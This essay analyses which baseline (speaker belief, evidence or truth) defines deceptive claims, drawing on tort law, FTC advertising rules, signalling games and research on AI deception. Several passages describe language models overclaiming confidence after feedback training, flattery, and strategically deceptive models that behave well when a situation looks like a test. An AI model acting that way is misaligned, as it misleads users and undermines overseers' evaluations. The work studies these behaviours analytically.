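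Using the taxpayer's evidence as the baseline gives odder results, because a listener's evidence is a good standard for judging the listener but a poor one for judging what they were told. The taxpayer's evidence consists largely of the reply itself and the assistant's record. If that record is good, a credence of 0.95 is sensible, and the reply passes even if the assistant had no grounds for this answer. If the record is poor, the reply fails, but the fault might be the taxpayer's for trusting too much. American courts often blame victims for this. Gergen (2018), in *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit*, criticises them for requiring that a victim's reliance be reasonable, because this lets a fraudster escape by arguing that a sensible person would have seen through the fraud.

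The taxpayer may also know facts that the assistant doesn't. If an employer has already reimbursed the expense, that could settle the question, but the assistant would have to ask, because no search of the tax rules would reveal it.

The argument from implied grounds suggests how to choose. A taxpayer who hears an unqualified answer probably assumes that the assistant has read the relevant rules, including any obvious exceptions. If it hasn't, the taxpayer is wrong about what the assistant checked, whatever a search would have found. If the assistant says that it has looked only at the general rule, the taxpayer no longer makes that assumption, and 0.80 is a fair baseline. So the evidence in hand should determine the baseline, and a skipped search should count against a speaker who implied they had done it.

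### Evidence that supports only a range

Two competent tax advisers might read the same rules and arrive at credences of 0.6 and 0.8 without either making a mistake. If the evidence supports any credence e from 0.6 to 0.8, the worsening test gives no single answer for the flat reply. The change in expected inaccuracy, 0.6525 − 0.9e, falls from +0.1125 at e = 0.6 to −0.0675 at e = 0.8, changing sign at e = 0.725. Using the midpoint, 0.7, gives +0.0225 (slightly harmful), but this weights both ends of the range equally, and the evidence may not support that weighting any more than it supports a single credence.

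One response is to condemn a claim only if it goes too far for every value in the range. This works with the overshoot test. The flat reply fails because it produces a credence of 0.95, which is higher than 0.8, while a reply that left the taxpayer at 0.75 would pass. With the worsening test, however, no claim could fail across the whole range. A claim does harm under that test only if the supported credence is below the midpoint between the taxpayer's old and new credences. Starting from 0.50, that midpoint can't be higher than 0.75, even if the taxpayer becomes certain, so every increase counts as an improvement when judged from 0.8. The logarithmic score avoids this result, because any reply that leaves the taxpayer above about 0.964 does harm throughout the range.

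Even with the overshoot test, this reply has the awkward consequence that speakers may convey more confidence when the evidence is vaguer. If the rules were so unclear that they supported any credence from 0.3 to 0.9, the assistant could leave the taxpayer with a credence of 0.9 without fault.

Alternatively, the standard could require the speaker to convey the range. The assistant might say that the rules lean towards yes, that advisers disagree, and that the chance is between 60% and 80%. That is enough for many taxpayers to decide. Someone who would claim the expense at any credence above 55% can go ahead, and someone who needs 90% should not. Only a taxpayer whose cut-off lies inside the range is left undecided, and that taxpayer has good reason to know that the rules don't settle the matter. The drawback is that the answer is longer and easier to misremember, since a listener may remember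 only "probably" or only the 80%.

### Fraud, negligence and innocent mistakes in the law

In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had wrongly told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The House of Lords concluded that the directors honestly believed this, though without reasonable grounds, and held that they had not committed deceit. To prove deceit, a plaintiff had to show that the speaker knew the statement was false, didn't believe it, or was reckless about whether it was true.

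Section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, lists three states of mind that make a misrepresentation fraudulent. As Gergen quotes them, the speaker knows or believes that the matter is not as they represent it, knows that they lack the confidence they state or imply, or knows that they lack the basis they state or imply. The clause about confidence is close to the speaker standard, and the clause about basis is close to the evidence standard, since a person can be sure of a claim and still know that they haven't checked it. But Gergen points out that all three clauses require the speaker to be aware of the fault, so an assistant that mistook a hunch for knowledge would not meet any of them.

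William Prosser and Page Keeton's treatise on torts explains why the clause about basis belongs to fraud. The Nebraska Supreme Court quoted it at length in *Nielsen v. Adams* (1986), which concerned a house with a leaking basement and is included in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*. According to the treatise, someone who claims to know a thing, while aware that they don't, intends to deceive about "the extent of his information" more than about the thing itself. This is the argument from implied grounds, limited to speakers who know that their grounds are weak. The treatise uses the same awareness to separate deceit from negligence. It adds that a jury may infer from the circumstances that a speaker "must have known that he did not know", which gives courts some room to hold people to a standard of reasonableness.

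Some courts and writers have gone further. *Actions For Damages For Misrepresentation*, a section of an older treatise on contracts, quotes Cooley's work on torts for the view that a person commits deceit by asserting as known fact something they believe but have no reason to believe. On that view, the sincerely overconfident assistant is deceitful. Rapp's *Torts* (1957) describes an Ohio decision that allowed buyers to sue a broker for deceit without proving that the broker knew the statement was false. Usually, though, fraud still depends on what the speaker thought. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), the lower court had cleared companies accused of submitting false claims because other people might honestly have misread an ambiguous phrase. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning and held that what mattered was what the companies themselves believed. The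 speaker standard applies the same test to an assistant that makes a well-supported claim without believing it.

These fraud rules apply only to false statements. A seller who guesses that the basement is dry, talks as if they had checked, and turns out to be right has not committed fraud. This may reflect the purpose of a lawsuit more than any view about deception, since a buyer with a dry basement has usually lost nothing.

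Negligent misrepresentation requires that a statement be false, but not that the speaker knew it was. Under section 552 of the Restatement, which the South Carolina Bar's *Negligent Misrepresentation* (2021) reproduces, a person is liable for supplying false information to guide others in their business if they fail to use reasonable care or competence "in obtaining or communicating the information". The duty of care in communicating matters here because a speaker can gather the evidence well and then overstate it. The Restatement's rules on physical harm also separate knowing from careless misstatements. As *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* shows, one section covers people who know that they lack the knowledge they profess, and another covers people who carelessly give false information.

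Where the law allows a claim for innocent misrepresentation, a speaker can be liable for a false statement however good their evidence was. Nebraska's highest court said in 1967 that a person could be liable even for a misrepresentation they honestly believed. It later narrowed that rule in *Nielsen*, holding that a seller with a reasonable basis for the statement should not be liable.

### Opinions and advertisements

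A person who says "I believe" has already admitted some doubt, so it is less obvious that they imply anything about their grounds. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this issue in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing homes. In the registration statement it had to file before selling shares to the public, it said it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, but they did not dispute that Omnicare's opinion was sincere.

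Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead investors about its basis. A reasonable investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects that the company has made some meaningful legal inquiry and that its own lawyers haven't advised the opposite. If the company leaves out important facts that conflict with those expectations, it is liable whether or not it meant to mislead. The evidence a company holds and the inquiry it skipped can therefore both count against it, but only if they conflict with what its words would lead a reasonable investor to assume. For example, a company whose six senior lawyers approved a practice wouldn't have to mention the doubts of one junior colleague.

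Under Kagan's opinion, showing that a company's opinion was wrong isn't enough to make the company liable. The Court didn't decide whether a company would be liable for a groundless opinion that proved correct, but a footnote suggests it wouldn't be. There the Court concludes that an executive who disbelieves her own opinion but happens to be right isn't liable, following an earlier decision in which it reasoned that such a statement is unlikely to harm anyone.

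Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with part of this but argued that the speaker's own idea of a reasonable basis should control. A client who takes a lawyer's advice, he said, assumes only that the lawyer did as much research as the lawyer thought necessary, because deciding how much is enough is part of the expertise the client relies on. If Scalia is right, a claim about grounds is a claim about what the speaker believes, and the evidence standard becomes the same as the speaker standard.

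Scalia's account seems to leave out the client's assumption that the lawyer is a sound judge of how much research to do. People defer to experts on that question because they make this assumption, and a flat answer gives them no reason to doubt it. If the lawyer had added, "I've done all the research I think this needs, though most lawyers would do a good deal more," the client would surely have trusted the advice less.

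Kagan thought companies worried about liability could disclose the basis of an opinion or make clear how tentative it is, which is close to conveying the range. Scalia wondered whether they would now have to write "in my highly tentative estimation". His complaint has some force for AI assistants too, because if an assistant attached the same hedge to every answer, its users would soon be unable to tell a guess from a well-researched reply.

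The FTC's rule on advertising is the closest legal match for the evidence standard. A company that makes an objective claim about its product implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim, and it must have that basis before the advertisement runs. If it doesn't, the FTC considers the advertisement both unfair and deceptive. Later proof that the claim is true doesn't remove the violation, though it may persuade the FTC not to bring a case or to seek a narrower order. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must have at least as much support as the advertisement conveys. This resembles an overshoot test because the FTC compares the support with the claim and doesn't ask what consumers believed beforehand.

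| Rule | Must the claim be false? | Must the speaker know of the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (section 526) | yes | yes, though awareness of a serious risk can be enough |
| Negligent misrepresentation (section 552) | yes | no, carelessness is enough |
| Innocent misrepresentation | yes | no |
| Sincere opinions in a registration statement (*Omnicare*) | not settled; being wrong is not enough | no |
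| Advertising claims (FTC) | no | no |

Only the advertising rule clearly covers a claim that is sincere, true and groundless.

### The confidence-evidence ratio

*The Polite Liar* tries to apply the evidence standard to language models. Its title refers to a model that answers fluently whether or not it has evidence. For example, the model might tell a customer when a package will arrive even though it has no access to delivery records. DeVilling blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiments of its own.

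DeVilling's example of the problem is a model that answers 50 trivia questions at 70% confidence and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it states every answer as plain fact, so users who fully believe it will be wrong 30% of the time. The example shows well how calibration can hide overclaiming. But it doesn't specifically support the evidence standard, because the wording also overstates the model's own confidence and so is deceptive by the speaker standard too. A model that was sure of its answers on poor evidence would have distinguished the two standards.

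DeVilling then proposes a confidence-evidence ratio:

Φ = expected confidence of the wording ÷ expected support from the evidence

DeVilling's measure compares the confidence of an answer's wording with the support for it. A value near 1 means the wording fits the evidence, well above 1 means overreach, and well below 1 means excessive caution. Hedges and qualifiers would indicate how confident the wording is. To measure support, DeVilling suggests using the answer's overlap with retrieved sources, its probability given a verified body of text, or its closeness to the model's training data. DeVilling acknowledges that none of these methods is ready for use, since overlap depends on the quality of the sources and an answer can fit the training data without being justified.

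Better measurements wouldn't remove all the difficulties. Suppose both quantities were credences between 0 and 1. The flat tax reply, at 0.95 on evidence that supports 0.60, would have a ratio of about 1.58. A warning that left someone with a credence of 0.019 that they will face an audit, when the evidence supported 0.012, would have the same ratio. The squared difference between the two credences is a much better guide to how far off each listener is. It is 0.1225 in the tax case and about 0.00005 in the audit case.

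Averaging could also hide mistakes. If an assistant conveys 0.95 confidence where the evidence supports 0.60, and 0.60 where it supports 0.95, the average confidence equals the average support and the ratio is 1, even though both answers misrepresent the strength of the evidence. The ratio would have to apply to each answer separately.

The proposed measures of support also leave open whose evidence counts. Closeness to the training data depends on what the model has absorbed, while overlap with retrieved sources depends on what a search found, and a popular mistake could score well on both. Counting hedges also measures only the confidence an answer expresses, which may differ from the credence it induces. The ratio handles ranges reasonably well. If the evidence supports anything from 0.6 to 0.8, the flat reply's ratio lies between about 1.19 and 1.58, which indicates overreach across the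 whole range. DeVilling's principle that wording should be in proportion to support is a sensible target for developers, but a difference would be a better measurement than a ratio.

### Negligence or deception

DeVilling is inconsistent about whether any of this is deception. In the abstract, DeVilling describes the problem as "not deception but structural indifference", following Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech without concern for the truth, yet later calls the communication of the perfectly calibrated model "deceptive". The inconsistency is understandable, because groundless confidence often looks more like carelessness than deception. Scalia made the same distinction when he wrote that a lawyer who does too little research but honestly thinks it is enough may be liable for malpractice but not for misrepresentation. Some AI policy proposals likewise use the term "negligent"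 falsehoods.

Negligence, however, concerns how a speaker prepared, and a negligent speaker doesn't always mislead the listener. An assistant that reads a single rule, and says that it has read only that rule, may have been careless, but it misleads nobody about its grounds. A listener can also be misled when the speaker wasn't negligent. If a careful assistant wrote "probably" and translation software turned this into "certainly", the taxpayer would have a false idea of the assistant's grounds even though it had taken every reasonable care.

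This shows that the evidence standard is more than a test for negligence, but not that every failure to meet it deserves to be called deception. That depends largely on what the speaker knows about its own grounds. "Negligent" is too mild a word for an assistant that knowingly passes off a hunch as research, but that assistant already fails the speaker standard. The evidence standard also covers an assistant that mistakes its hunch for knowledge. The objection is most persuasive in that case, because the assistant is already being candid.

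The law awards different damages for fraud and negligence. Suppose a buyer pays $10,000 for a car that the seller said was worth $12,000 but is really worth $7,000. Under the Massachusetts instructions, a buyer who proves fraud can generally recover $5,000, the difference between the promised and real values. A buyer who proves only negligence recovers $3,000, the difference between the price and the real value. In both cases, the court may add other expenses that the misstatement caused. Calling both sellers deceivers would blur a distinction that courts have been careful to preserve.

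On the other hand, the FTC has for decades called advertisements "deceptive" because of the impression they give, without accusing every advertiser of dishonesty. A taxpayer could call an assistant's answer deceptive in the same sense, while leaving open whether the assistant deceived anyone. This usage is practical for AI systems because an investigator can often check which rules an assistant retrieved before it answered, but it is much harder to establish whether the assistant was aware of how little evidence it had.

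## The truth standard: moving the listener away from the facts

Under the truth standard, the baseline is t, the fact itself, and the test is whether the claim moved the taxpayer away from t. Applying this test doesn't require knowing what the assistant was aware of.

The case for the truth standard starts with the harm to the listener. A taxpayer whose credence that an expense is deductible rises from 0.50 to 0.95 will probably file a wrong return if it isn't. The penalty is the same whether the assistant was lying, guessing or honestly mistaken, even if the rules looked favourable beforehand. Krauss traced the wrong of lying to the risk of this kind of loss. A defender of the truth standard can reply that the risk matters only because the loss does, so we should measure the loss whenever we can.

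Measuring how far a claim moves the listener away from the facts doesn't require knowing what the speaker believes or intends, which helps when the speaker may have no mind. Fallis and Lewis point out that the traditional definition of deception excludes fireflies and butterflies, which mislead their predators and prey without intending to. AI researchers have a similar problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that telling strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models there may be no fact that settles such claims.

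Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured deception by its effect on the listener in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They had language models hold conversations in which, for example, a seller describes a house to a buyer, and used another model to estimate the buyer's beliefs about each feature of the house. Their measure, "belief misalignment", takes the total distance between those beliefs and the true features at the end of the conversation, subtracts the distance at the start, and divides by the number of things the seller said. A positive score means that the buyer's estimated beliefs ended up further from the truth than they started.

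Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements and 0.738 for a measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction. This is good evidence that people care about the effect on the listener and not just about false sentences. It is much weaker evidence that the effect should be measured against the truth rather than the speaker's beliefs, because the seller had a list of the true features, so a buyer who ended up far from the facts also ended up far from what the seller believed.

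The measure uses plain distance, which gave absurd results earlier when the baseline was a probability. When the baseline is the truth about a single yes-or-no fact, plain distance and the Brier score always give the same answer on whether a belief got worse. With several facts, they can differ. Suppose a house has both a garage and a garden. The buyer starts at 0.50 on each and ends at 0.90 for the garage and 0.15 for the garden. The total distance from the truth falls from 1.00 to 0.95, but the summed Brier score rises from 0.50 to about 0.73. A buyer who mainly wanted a garden would agree with the Brier score's result, which is that the beliefs got worse overall.

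### Why "10% likely" can't be an overclaim

Suppose a taxpayer thinks the chance of an audit is 30%. The assistant, which has good statistics, says the chance is 10%, the taxpayer believes it, and no audit happens. Since t is 0, any credence above zero is too high by the overshoot test, including the taxpayer's new credence of 0.10. Yet the taxpayer's Brier score has improved from 0.09 to 0.01.

The overshoot test would also give a different result if the assistant had said there was a 90% chance of no audit. That statement induces the same opinion, but 0.90 doesn't overshoot 1, and no credence in a true proposition can be too high. The truth standard therefore needs the worsening test, which gives the same result for a proposition and its denial.

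The price is the gap that Benton's first case exposed: an assistant that confirms a mistake the taxpayer is already certain of passes.

### Skyrms's signals and the three cups

The best-known version of the truth standard comes from Brian Skyrms's book *Signals* (2010), which Fallis and Lewis quote and criticise. Skyrms uses sender-receiver games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced. The sender observes which of several possible states the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each player's payoff depends on the state and the act.

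For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender also uses it systematically and this benefits the sender and harms the receiver. He wants the theory to apply even to bacteria, so the probabilities needn't be anyone's credences.

Fallis and Lewis illustrate one of his games with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers. A male has to choose where to mate. Terrestrial females can mate on the beach or on dry land, and amphibious females can mate on the beach or in the water. Both types get a payoff of 10 on the beach and 2 in their other location, while the male gets 8 on the beach and 10 in the other location. Aquatic females can mate only in the water.

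Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal, and aquatic females use another. When an amphibious female gives the shared signal, the male rules out the aquatic type and goes to the beach. His probability for each of the other two types rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so he now thinks it more likely that she is terrestrial, although she isn't. Her payoff is 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and his is 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition, she has deceived him.

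Fallis and Lewis reply with an example. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you lift the third, which is empty. Your probabilities also shift from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). You have plainly learned something, even though one of the two remaining cups is also empty and you now think it more likely to hold the ball. If the ball is under the second cup, your Brier score, summed over the three cups, has improved from about 0.67 to 0.50.

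Under Skyrms's criterion, a change in probabilities and its exact reversal can also both count as misleading. Suppose three states start out equally likely and the first is the true one. A signal that raises the probabilities of the first two states to 2/5 each is misleading by this criterion, because the second state is false. A second signal that undoes the change is also misleading, because it raises the probability of the third state, which is false too, from 1/5 back to 1/3.

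Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal is misleading if and only if it makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate. By this standard the shared signal is not misleading, but other signals in the same game are. Suppose terrestrial females give signal A seven times in nine and signal B otherwise, while amphibious females do the reverse. A male who sees A from an amphibious female then assigns probability 7/9 to terrestrial, 2/9 to amphibious and 0 to the third type, so the probability of her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9. He still does best by going to the beach, she still gets a payoff of 10, and no female could do better by signalling differently. Fallis and Lewis accept that this is deception.

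Their correction makes no difference to the taxpayer's question, because with only two possible answers, raising the probability of the false one always lowers the probability of the true one. It matters for questions with more possible answers, such as a medical diagnosis. A doctor who correctly rules out one disease raises the probability of several others that the patient doesn't have.

### The firefly

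Skyrms's example of deception is a female firefly of the genus *Photuris* that imitates the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eats the males that respond. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a fictional version with numbers. A male approaching a patch of forest assigns a probability of 1/3 to a mate being there, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes him certain that a mate is there. The first predator to copy the flash therefore makes him certain of a mate that isn't there.

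Over many generations, males may adapt until their response to the flash fits the new facts. If every predator now copies the flash, it rules out only the empty patch and leaves probabilities of 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. When a predator is there, the flash has doubled the male's probability for the truth. Fallis and Lewis therefore conclude that the predator's signal, though sneaky, is no longer deceptive. They admit that it seems deceptive and accept this as a drawback of their definition.

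Whether they have to accept it depends on the score and on how rare predators are. The table gives the Brier score summed over all the possibilities, where lower is better.

| Case | Probability of the truth | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First predator to copy the flash | 1/6 to 0 | 1.06 to 2.00 (worse) | worse |
| After males adapt | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1.06 to 0.89 (better) | better |
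| After males adapt, rarer predators (mate 0.45, predator 0.05, nothing 0.50) | 0.05 to 0.10 | 1.36 to 1.62 (worse) | better |
| Hostile witness | 1/4 to 1/3 | 0.75 to 0.89 (worse) | better |

With rarer predators, the Brier score gives the intuitive result that the flash misleads the male, but it does so by implying that correctly learning that the patch isn't empty harmed him. Fallis and Lewis hold that eliminating a false possibility is progress wherever the ball is, so they can't use the Brier score to avoid the firefly problem without weakening their argument from the cups.

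The hostile witness example comes from a reader's comment on the post. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, south, east or west. Everyone knows that two-thirds of witnesses want to help and one-third want to hinder. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says it is in the south. The searcher now gives the south a probability of 2/3 and the north 1/3, up from 1/4, so the searcher has more credence in the truth but walks in the opposite direction. The commenter suggests judging a signal by its effect on the searcher's decision. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, likewise thinks that a distorted picture of the payoffs probably matters more to a receiver than one of the probabilities.

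Audience adjustment helps an overconfident assistant less than it helps the adapted firefly. If taxpayers have learned that the assistant's unhedged answers are right 70% of the time, hearing one raises their credence in it from 0.50 to only 0.70. A wrong answer still moves them away from the truth, though by less than it did before they learned this.

### Senders who already know the truth

In all these games the sender observes the true state, so the sender's credence in each state is 0 or 1, the sender's evidence supports exactly that credence, and both match the facts. Since belief, evidence and truth all give the same baseline, these games can't be used to determine which one defines deception. Skyrms could have described his deceptive signals as moving the receiver away from what the sender knows, and every verdict would have been the same.

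The economist Joel Sobel starts from the same assumption but compares the message with others the sender could have sent. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), he calls a message deceptive if one of those others would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth, in a sense he defines precisely. For a yes-or-no question, this means the receiver would have given the true answer a higher probability. Telling part of the truth is therefore deceptive if the sender could have revealed all of it. The amphibious female's shared signal would be deceptive if she also had one that identified her type.

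The worsening test compares the receiver's beliefs after a message with their prior beliefs. Sobel objects that under this comparison a message could count as deceptive even if the receiver would have formed the same beliefs whatever the sender said, and that in some situations every available message would be deceptive. Under his own definition, a sender with finitely many messages can always avoid deceiving.

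That guarantee depends on the sender knowing the truth. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.70 that an expense is deductible and has three possible replies: "deductible", which leaves the taxpayer with a credence of 0.95; "probably deductible", which leaves them at 0.70; and "not deductible", which leaves them at 0.05. Only "probably deductible" reports the assistant's opinion accurately, but it is deceptive by the truth standard whatever the tax law is. If the expense is deductible, "deductible" would have left the taxpayer closer to the truth, and if it isn't, "not deductible" would have done so.

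Sobel suggests extensions to his model that avoid this result by changing the baseline. Where sender and receiver have different beliefs about the world, he would apply his definitions from the sender's perspective. For probabilistic statements, one option he gives is to treat the sender's probabilities as the state the message describes. "Probably" then passes because it matches the assistant's credence, while the flat "deductible" fails. When the sender is uncertain, Sobel's definition becomes a version of the speaker standard.

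*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) builds on Sobel with a sender who sees only a noisy signal of the true state. The sender's "deception cost" grows with the squared distance between what the receiver comes to expect and what the sender expects after seeing the signal. Suppose a company's true value is 12, and its manager sees a signal of 10 but, allowing for noise, expects the value to be 5. If investors end up expecting 5, the deception cost is zero. If they end up expecting 10, the cost is positive, even though they are closer to the truth.

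When Bertomeu and Cheynel let the sender's beliefs differ from the facts, they measure deception against the beliefs. Their sender draws exactly the conclusion its signal supports, so the speaker and evidence standards coincide. A model that separated all three standards would need a sender who misjudges its own evidence, as the sincerely overconfident assistant does.

### Telling deception from accident

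The truth baseline on its own would make every honest mistake deceptive. Skyrms excludes accidents by requiring that the sender benefit. If the sender benefits from misleading the receiver, natural selection or learning will make the sender do it more often, which explains the receiver's worse beliefs without appealing to anyone's intentions.

Fallis and Lewis agree but argue that Skyrms chose the wrong test of benefit. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what it would have been had the receiver known the truth. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, and the sender would have earned 0 had the receiver known the truth. But another signal, which leaves the receiver's beliefs unchanged, would have earned 12, and the sender's average payoff in that state is 4.5. Since the misleading signal does worse than average, selection makes it rarer, so the benefit Skyrms measures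 doesn't explain why the sender uses it. Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, because people often deceive others to help them and because the receiver's loss doesn't help explain the signal.

For a language model, training can play the role of selection. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* recommends reading "reward" mechanically, as whatever makes a behaviour more frequent. This helps separate deception from mistakes when an assistant is sincerely overconfident. Suppose human raters preferred an assistant's unhedged answers because they couldn't tell which ones were false, and would have preferred a hedge if they had known. Training then reinforced the false answers because they misled the raters. If the assistant is overconfident only because it learned an outdated tax rule, its reply is a mistake, since no reward for misleading anyone explains it.

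Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in their survey *AI Deception*, define deception by AI systems functionally. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the signaller's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the signaller. They add that the receiver's belief needn't be false. But for a series of signals, they use the truth as the baseline instead of the signaller's belief. "Sustained deception" occurs when the receiver's beliefs persistently diverge from the truth in a way that increases or could increase the signaller's benefit.

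The two parts can lead to different verdicts on the same assistant. One sincerely overconfident answer isn't deceptive, because the taxpayer ends up agreeing with the assistant. A long conversation full of such answers could count as sustained deception, even though the assistant believed every one. The definition for single signals also depends on what the system believes, which a functional approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

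The survey's tests for telling strategic falsehoods from ordinary errors are more useful. They check whether the system produces the false signal more often when it benefits from doing so, whether the signal recurs reliably in similar situations, and whether it changes what receivers believe and do. An investigator could run the first test by asking an assistant the same tax questions while varying how much the setting rewards confidence.

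None of these tests shows whether the system planned anything. Smith and colleagues distinguish a stick insect, whose body fools predators automatically, from an opossum that plays dead by instinct when threatened, and distinguish both from a poker player who bluffs by considering what an opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues set such cases aside because developers can find and reduce simpler kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery, by watching what models do. A model that deceives strategically might behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, so they want detectors that work without behavioural evidence. The functional approach is therefore better suited to habitual overconfidence than to strategic deception.

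An arrangement also isn't exploitative just because the sender benefits. Martínez describes a signalling pattern for Skyrms's game that lies halfway between the best outcome for females and the best for males. Without signals, the male would always choose the water, and the average payoffs would be 4 for females and about 6.7 for males. The halfway pattern raises them to about 7.3 and 9.3. But amphibious females sometimes give a signal that lowers the probability of their true type from 1/3 to 0.3, which misleads the male by both the Brier and logarithmic scores. Martínez doesn't dispute Skyrms's definition of deception, only the suggestion that the females are manipulating anyone. That seems right, but a higher average payoff doesn't help a listener who needed the truth on one particular occasion.

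### The objection from luck

An assistant that has barely looked at the rules tells a taxpayer flatly that an expense is deductible, and it happens to be. The reply passes the truth standard because it moves the taxpayer towards the truth. If the expense hadn't been deductible, the reply would have failed, although the assistant would have acted in the same way.

A defender of the truth standard can answer that we can call the assistant reckless without saying it deceived anyone about the expense, just as we can blame Sartre's prisoner for lying even though his lie deceived nobody about the hiding place.

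The defender can also apply the truth standard to what the flat answer implies about its grounds. If the assistant never checked the relevant rules, a taxpayer who now thinks it did has moved away from the truth about that, whether or not the answer is correct. The truth standard then covers many of the claims that the evidence standard was meant to catch. This approach doesn't help if the assistant read all the right rules but overestimated how strongly they supported its answer. The taxpayer may then have no false belief about what the assistant did, only too much trust in its judgment.

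Careful claims that prove false are a bigger problem. Suppose the assistant leaves the taxpayer at 0.95, as the evidence supports. In about five of every hundred such cases, the expense won't be deductible and the reply will fail the truth standard. More cautious replies fail more often. If the evidence supports only 0.60 and the assistant moves the taxpayer from 0.50 to 0.60, about 40 in every hundred replies move the taxpayer the wrong way. Each of these failures raises the Brier score by only 0.11, compared with 0.6525 for a failed claim at 0.95, but calling 40% of a well-calibrated assistant's hedges at 0.60 deceptive would be absurd.

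Most of these cases no longer count as deception if the standard also requires that the speaker benefit from misleading the listener. If users value the assistant because the answers it gives at 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, it gains nothing when the less likely answer turns out to be right. Some listeners still end up further from the truth, and it is fair to call them misled, but usually not deceived. Averaging the effect over many claims would cancel out much of the luck, but a taxpayer facing a penalty wants to know about the one answer they relied on.

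## One claim, eight situations: where the standards disagree

Eight situations show where the three standards disagree. In each, the taxpayer reads the same reply, which raises their credence from 0.50 to 0.95. The situations differ in three ways. The assistant's own credence s is 0.60 or 0.95, the evidence supports a credence e of 0.60 or 0.95, and the expense is or isn't deductible.

A claim fails a standard when it increases expected inaccuracy. The change is +0.1125 with a baseline of 0.60 and −0.2025 with a baseline of 0.95. Judged by the facts, the change is −0.2475 if the expense is deductible and +0.6525 if it isn't. The overshoot test gives the same results here, because the induced credence of 0.95 is higher than the baselines of 0.60 and 0 but not higher than those of 0.95 and 1.

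| Situation | s | e | t | Speaker standard | Evidence standard | Truth standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing overclaim, true | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | fails | fails | passes |
| Knowing overclaim, false | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| Underconfident speaker, true | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 | fails | passes | passes |
| Underconfident speaker, false | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 | fails | passes | fails |
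| Sincere overconfidence, true | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 | passes | fails | passes |
| Sincere overconfidence, false | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | passes | fails | fails |
| Well-founded claim, true | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | passes | passes | passes |
| Well-founded claim, false | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | passes | passes | fails |

All three standards agree in only two of the eight situations, but the situations aren't equally common. When the evidence supports a credence of 0.95, only about 5 claims in 100 should be false, so a well-founded claim nearly always passes all three. When the evidence supports 0.60, about 60 in 100 should be true, so an assistant that knowingly overclaims on such evidence passes the truth standard more often than not.

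Several older rules combine these columns. The traditional definition of deception requires a false belief and a speaker who knows better, so the claim must fail roughly both the speaker standard and the truth standard. The match is only rough because an assistant with a credence of 0.60 doesn't disbelieve what it says. Negligent misrepresentation requires a false statement and carelessness, which is roughly a failure of both the evidence and truth standards. Each combination covers two of the eight situations. Combining standards makes accusations rarer, but a speaker who passes either standard is then excused altogether. For instance, neither rule covers a knowing overclaimer whose answer happens to be right.

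### Sincere overconfidence that proves true

Here the reply fails only the evidence standard. The assistant believed what it told the taxpayer, and the claim was true, but the assistant had no good reason to be so sure. This reply differs from a knowing overclaim that proves true only in the assistant's credence, so anyone who considers only the knowing overclaim deceptive must think that sincerity excuses the speaker.

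Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, argues that to deceive someone else, a speaker must cause a belief that the speaker thinks false or isn't convinced of, and must offer evidence for it that the speaker considers fake or insufficient. The overconfident assistant meets neither condition, since it is convinced of its answer and thinks its evidence is good enough.

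The condition applies at the moment of speaking, so the salesperson who rehearsed a pitch until it felt true doesn't count as deceptive either. That seems too lenient on someone who avoided the complaints file to sound sure, but it is more plausible for an assistant that weighed the rules badly.

### A well-supported claim that proves false

This reply fails only the truth standard, so whether it counts as deceptive depends on whether luck should matter. The assistant weighed the evidence correctly and reported its opinion faithfully. If the expense had been deductible, the same reply would have met all three standards.

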